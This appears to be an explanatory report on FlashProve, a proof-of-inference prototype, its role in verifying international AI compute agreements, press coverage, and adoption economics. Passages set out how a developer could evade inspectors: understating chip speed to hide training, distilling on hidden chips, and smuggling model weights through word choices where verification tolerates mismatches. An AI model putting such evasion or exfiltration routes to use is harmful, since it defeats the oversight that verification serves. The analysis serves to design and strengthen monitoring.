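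The company could still cheat in several ways with valid proofs. For example, it could copy one genuine exchange a million times, and every copy would pass because the statement about the weights would still be true. Inspectors would have to look for repeated work, a problem for which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines solutions. They would also have to count prompt and reply tokens separately, because a model takes much less chip time to read a token than to write one.

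The company could also understate how fast its chips run. If each chip actually handled 2,000 tokens a second, the declared work would need only about 67,500 chips. The other 32,500 could repeat Llama 3.1's training in about five weeks, even though every record was genuine. FlashProve can't detect this because its proofs don't show how long the original computation took or which chip performed it. Inspectors would need their own estimate of the chips' maximum speed and would have to update it whenever the software improved.

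Cankaya considers totals like these too coarse to catch a determined cheat and wants evidence that identifies each run of a model, along with the hardware and the time. The example supports this view, because a modest error in the assumed speed can hide a large training run. But totals could still expose a company that diverts most of its chips.

### Inference that helps to train another model

Even a perfect account of inference would not guarantee that training had stopped. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference and can take up much of the computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this kind of training as increasingly important for the abilities of the strongest models.

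FlashProve could interfere with the usual training method, because every adjustment changes the model's weights, so its next attempts would no longer match an approved commitment. But a company could have an approved model write text, then use that text to train a second model on a smaller, hidden group of chips, and all the proofs would pass. To catch this, inspectors would have to look at what the text was for or find the hidden chips.

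A permitted model can also be used for forbidden work. Cankaya regards this as the hardest violation to detect and gives covert influence campaigns as an example of a use that a treaty might ban. Proof that a permitted model wrote the propaganda would not reveal the violation unless someone also read the text.

### Proofs of training

An agreement might permit some training below a limit, and inspectors would then need evidence about the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system to provide it. Before training starts, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, training data and initial weights. During training, the developer's chips publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. Taps, which are separate devices on the network cables, hash the data that passes between the machines so that the developer can't later invent a training run.

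An auditor then picks steps at random. For each one, the developer reloads the weights from that point, repeats the step, and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that sampled values follow from one another and match the published hashes. The model's design, data and weights stay secret. For a model with 405 billion parameters, keeping the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes of storage, a modest amount for a company that trains such models.

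The proof checks the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, so it would avoid FlashProve's mismatch between the served model and the whole-number version. The developer could also prove claims along the way, for example that total computation is still below a legal threshold. The researchers estimate that the extra work during training would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million run. Most of this would pay for making the chips round identically every time.

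These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The design covers only the first and largest stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights for every token, which excludes mixture-of-experts models like Maverick. It would also not yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres. Like FlashProve, it can check only the training that a developer declares.

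### Which methods could be ready first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for proofs of training to take about 36 months from June 2026, which would mean 2029. They estimate that custom chips secure enough for verification will take six to ten years, so they could arrive between 2032 and 2036.

Cankaya thinks replay could be ready sooner and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. In Cankaya's design, network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. Both countries keep the hashes, but only the servers' owner keeps the data. When the inspecting country challenges a random selection of hashes, the owner feeds the matching data into an isolated room inside its own facility. Each country has its own computers there to rerun the work, and a verdict leaves the room only if both sets of computers produce the same one.

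With this arrangement, neither country has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya advises against trying to design a processor that rivals could both trust, since nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to do this for much simpler electronics, with little success. The taps and other parts should be available off the shelf. Cankaya wants a system that can be installed in weeks or months and costs less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of what the monitored hardware costs.

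Proofs would have a large advantage over the isolated room, because the owner would never have to load its weights and customers' text into a place that holds a rival's machines. FlashProve makes proofs a more realistic option. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times is for inference, which is easier to prove, but at that level overhead is no longer the main obstacle to sampling.

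Mismatches that occur without cheating are a bigger problem. Cankaya notes that a failed check could be due to cheating, a software fault or a random chip error. Treating every failure as cheating would soon wreck the agreement through false alarms, but inspectors who excuse failures too easily could miss real cheating. At the 6.8% disagreement rate that FlashProve's documentation gives for Wikipedia text, about 3,100 of the 46,000 proofs in the worked example would fail without any cheating.

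Tolerating these failures would also let a cheat smuggle out data through its choice of words. Suppose a data centre sends out 100 trillion reply tokens a month and could hide one bit wherever the two versions disagree. At the same 6.8% rate, it could hide about 850 gigabytes a month, enough for all the weights of a very large model. Exact replay prevents this, which is probably its strongest advantage over FlashProve in an agreement between rivals.

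Restrictions on network cables could support either method. When many servers train a model together, they have to exchange updates about as large as the model, while a chatbot's servers mostly send and receive text. On a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending an update to a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 28 hours. Developers can compress updates and exchange them less often, so such a limit would slow hidden training but might not stop it.

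*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six methods that fail in different ways. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. According to the paper, a capable state would probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start first, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They are also among the few methods that could reveal an undeclared data centre.

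## How the press and industry responded, and who might adopt it

Technology reporters covered FlashProve within about two days of its release, mostly by summarising Anthropic's post. No hosting company, relay, rival laboratory or named cryptographer outside the project is known to have commented in those first days. The most detailed responses came later in November, from two people working on competing designs. By early December no company was known to have adopted the system.

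### What the reports stressed

Razzaq published an article for developers late on 3 November. It opens with a summary of speeds and hardware needs, which lists proving speed as the main strength and overhead as the main weakness. Pogorelec, writing a few hours later, focused more on the contents of the repository and on Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match.

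Constantin, writing for The Next Web on 5 November, connected the release to disputes between AI companies. Some laboratories had that year accused rivals of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Constantin suggested customers of routing services could use proofs to check that they had not received a distilled copy.

In China, 孙 wrote a long article for the technology site Zhidx that included a section on the system's limits. 杨's report for Synced covered the cryptography in more detail and put more emphasis on the gain in speed.

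Pogorelec's headline includes the word "prototype", but some others could give the impression of a finished product. 孙's translates roughly as "Verify an AI's true identity in 17 seconds!" Those seconds cover only the check, after the provider has spent between one and four minutes making the proof. In the article, 孙 calls FlashProve a research prototype that needs the provider's cooperation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) has the headline "Anthropic creates system that proves which AI model generated a response", with the word "prototype" in the line below. When people share Constantin's article, the title includes the claim that FlashProve "can prove which AI model really answered you". Someone who read only these headlines might expect to be able to check their own chatbot, but they can't unless its provider makes the proofs.

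Anthropic makes the same broad claim as the reporters in its own summary, where it writes that proofs of inference let a provider prove where "each response" came from. However, the main test checked only one token per reply.

The coverage contains a few outright errors. Constantin writes in the introduction to an article that FlashProve can "check" a 400-billion-parameter model on one H100, but the H100 makes the proof and an ordinary processor checks it, as the article later explains. Razzaq calls FlashProve faster than earlier open-source "systems" on the same model, but Constantin, citing Anthropic's post, says there had been only one earlier proof of that model. 孙 once calls FlashProve a model. 杨 overstates the gain in checking speed, as mentioned earlier.

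Constantin reports the overhead as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of "running the model normally", and 孙 introduces it in much the same way, but Anthropic's comparison covered only prefill. A company that relied on these descriptions would overestimate how much proofs add to its total bill.

### Reactions from the field

孙 reproduces two anonymous posts from X. One is a joke in which FlashProve pulls off a flagship model's mask and finds a cheap model underneath. In the other, a user asks who would pay such a high price. Two posts are weak evidence of industry opinion, although the second raises a real problem.

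According to EconoTimes' *StarkWare Co-Founder Sees a Possible Role for Starknet in AI Safety* (2026), published the same week, Eli Ben-Sasson said that his company's type of proof might play a part in AI safety. He was speaking about the departure of Abdel Bakhta, who had led StarkWare's work on verifiable AI and wanted to concentrate on AI safety. The remarks were probably unrelated to FlashProve, which the article doesn't mention. StarkWare has a commercial interest in such proofs, and one of FlashProve's developers works there.

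The fullest technical response came from Solberg, whose Sable is a direct competitor. Solberg's comparison includes results that favour FlashProve, such as its being much faster per active parameter on mixture-of-experts models. These results are fairly good evidence of FlashProve's speed, since a competitor has no reason to flatter it. Song's FlashProve-Next would remove one obstacle to adoption by leaving the provider's serving software unchanged, but it would check each answer less rigorously.

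Papers from earlier in the year show what specialists expected before the release. In February, Pal and colleagues wrote that zero-knowledge proofs of inference were thousands of times slower than inference itself, and therefore infeasible for large models. Anchuri and colleagues, several of whom work at the blockchain company Offchain Labs, called the prover's overhead "prohibitive". Both groups were proposing alternatives that needed less computation, so they had reason to emphasise the overhead, but their descriptions matched the older systems they cited.

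Opinion had begun to change by May. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois spoke there about two years of rapid gains in speed, and the report concludes that real-time proofs for frontier models were becoming plausible "in coming years". Six months later, FlashProve brought the overhead below 100 times prefill, though its proofs still arrive well after the answer.

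### Use since the release

As of early December 2026, no one was known to have deployed, forked or extended FlashProve's code. FlashProve-Next is the closest thing to a follow-up. A month is a short time for a company to adopt new cryptographic software, especially an unmaintained prototype.

Anthropic said publicly before the May workshop that it would develop a prototype of provable inference, which it compared to "signing" a model's outputs. The release fulfils that commitment but does not oblige Anthropic to offer proofs for Claude.

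### Model makers

A model maker that adopts FlashProve has to pay for the proofs and disclose its model's architecture. It must also publish a new commitment whenever it changes the weights, so it can no longer update a model quietly. The proofs give customers evidence they could use against the maker in court, but they also give the maker a way to answer accusations that it has secretly switched models.

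*AViD Workshop 2026* names another benefit, which doesn't depend on customers. Developers want to know if an employee or intruder has tampered with a model in service. Internal security may be the most natural first use, because the company paying for the check is also the one it protects.

A model's maker already has the weights, so it can check a sample of its answers by rerunning them, which takes a small fraction of the computation needed to prove them. Proofs would help if the maker feared that an intruder might control both the server that answers and the one that reruns the answers. The intruder could make the second server report a match, but couldn't forge a proof that passes on a separate computer. That computer wouldn't need the weights, so they couldn't be stolen from it.

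### Honest resellers and hosts

A reseller of a closed model can't make proofs because it doesn't have the weights. It would have to buy proofs from the maker and pass them on, so its customers can get them only if the maker offers them.

A host of an open model can run the prover itself, and whether this pays depends on how much customers worry about substitution. Suppose a genuine answer is worth 10 cents to a customer, a substitute's answer is worth 6, and one host in five always uses a substitute. An answer from an unknown host is then worth 9.2 cents on average:

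0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2

A host that could prove its honesty could charge up to 0.8 cents more per answer, just enough to cover the chip time for proving each one, which costs about two thirds of a cent. If only one host in twenty cheated, the premium would fall to 0.2 cents and a host that proved every answer would lose money. Random spot checks cost far less, so they could be profitable in either case if the host had enough customers to cover the cost of adapting and maintaining the software.

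Proofs for open models also have to compete with cheaper checks such as Token-DiFR.

### Dishonest resellers

A reseller that swaps models won't offer proofs, and at first this will hardly hurt it, because most honest companies won't offer them either.

Suppose 20 of 100 hosts are dishonest and none of those 20 offers proofs:

| Honest hosts that offer proofs | Hosts that don't | Share of those that are dishonest |
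|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 22% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 70 | 30 | 67% |
| 80 | 20 | 100% |

A host's refusal to adopt proofs becomes a strong warning to customers only after most honest hosts have adopted them. If only ten have, a customer learns almost nothing from another host's refusal. Widespread adoption is hard to reach while each host pays for its own proofs and can expect only a small premium in return.

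Customers of the shadow APIs often live where the model's maker doesn't sell access, so even after the warning they may have no other provider to switch to. Pal and colleagues also note that third-party hosts often aren't strictly vetted.

A dishonest reseller could put a "verified" badge on its website and count on customers not to run the verifier. It could also send valid proofs for a cheaper model along with that model's commitment. The second trick fails if customers get the commitment from the advertised model's maker, but few would know to do that. The check would have to run automatically in the software that customers use to call the model.

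### Business customers

Business customers have much to gain from proofs, but most are too small to demand them. A bank that spends millions on a model could require spot checks in its contract, but a small law firm probably couldn't, even though proving one important answer would be worth many times what the proof costs.

Small customers would benefit from the bank's checks if the provider couldn't tell which answers the bank would check and treated all its customers alike. Each customer would then have a reason to leave the negotiating to someone else. A trade association or an insurer could avoid this problem by negotiating on behalf of many customers at once.

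A business choosing how to verify a model's output today may not need a proof of this kind. noze advised in August that the choice depends on the guarantee required, and that businesses could already use hardware attestation to show an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment. The unmaintained prototype released in November doesn't change that advice for most companies.

### Evaluators and regulators

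*AViD Workshop 2026* describes independent evaluators as short of resources and often poorly informed about how developers build their models. They are therefore unlikely to pay for provers or be able to insist on proofs. They could ask for a commitment as a condition of publishing an evaluation, but a developer could refuse and lose little.

A regulator could legally require proofs from providers that would otherwise refuse, or a government could ask for them in its contracts for AI services. Either way, the provider would pay first and probably pass some of the cost on. Acting too early is risky, because requiring today's FlashProve would impose a 1,024-token window and unaudited code on services that handle much longer texts.

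### The precedent of signed email

Email had a similar problem, because anyone could put a false sender address on a message. DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, became an internet standard in 2007. The sender's mail server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key that the sender's domain publishes.

For years, a missing signature on an email was little evidence of forgery, because many honest companies didn't sign their mail. A forger could leave the signature out, as a dishonest reseller can leave out a proof. PayPal and eBay partly solved this by signing all their mail and agreeing with large mail providers on how to handle unsigned messages sent in their names. In 2008 Gmail announced that it was rejecting messages that appeared to come from either company but failed the signature check. Gmail's users didn't have to do anything to be protected.

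DMARC, published in 2012, made such arrangements available to everyone. It lets a domain's owner publish a request that receiving servers reject mail that fails authentication. Many owners still didn't use it. In February 2024, almost seventeen years after the DKIM standard for signing email appeared, Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Google later said that its users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year.

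Google could do this because senders needed to reach its users and signing a message costs almost nothing. A large cloud company or a government would be best placed to make a similar demand of companies that make closed AI models, and it would need to persuade only a few of them. But each proof would cost those companies far more than a signature costs a mail server.

The PayPal arrangement may be the more useful example for now. A maker could promise proofs for one product, publish its commitment, and agree with one large customer that a missing proof counts as a failure. The customer would then have useful evidence even if no other company took part.
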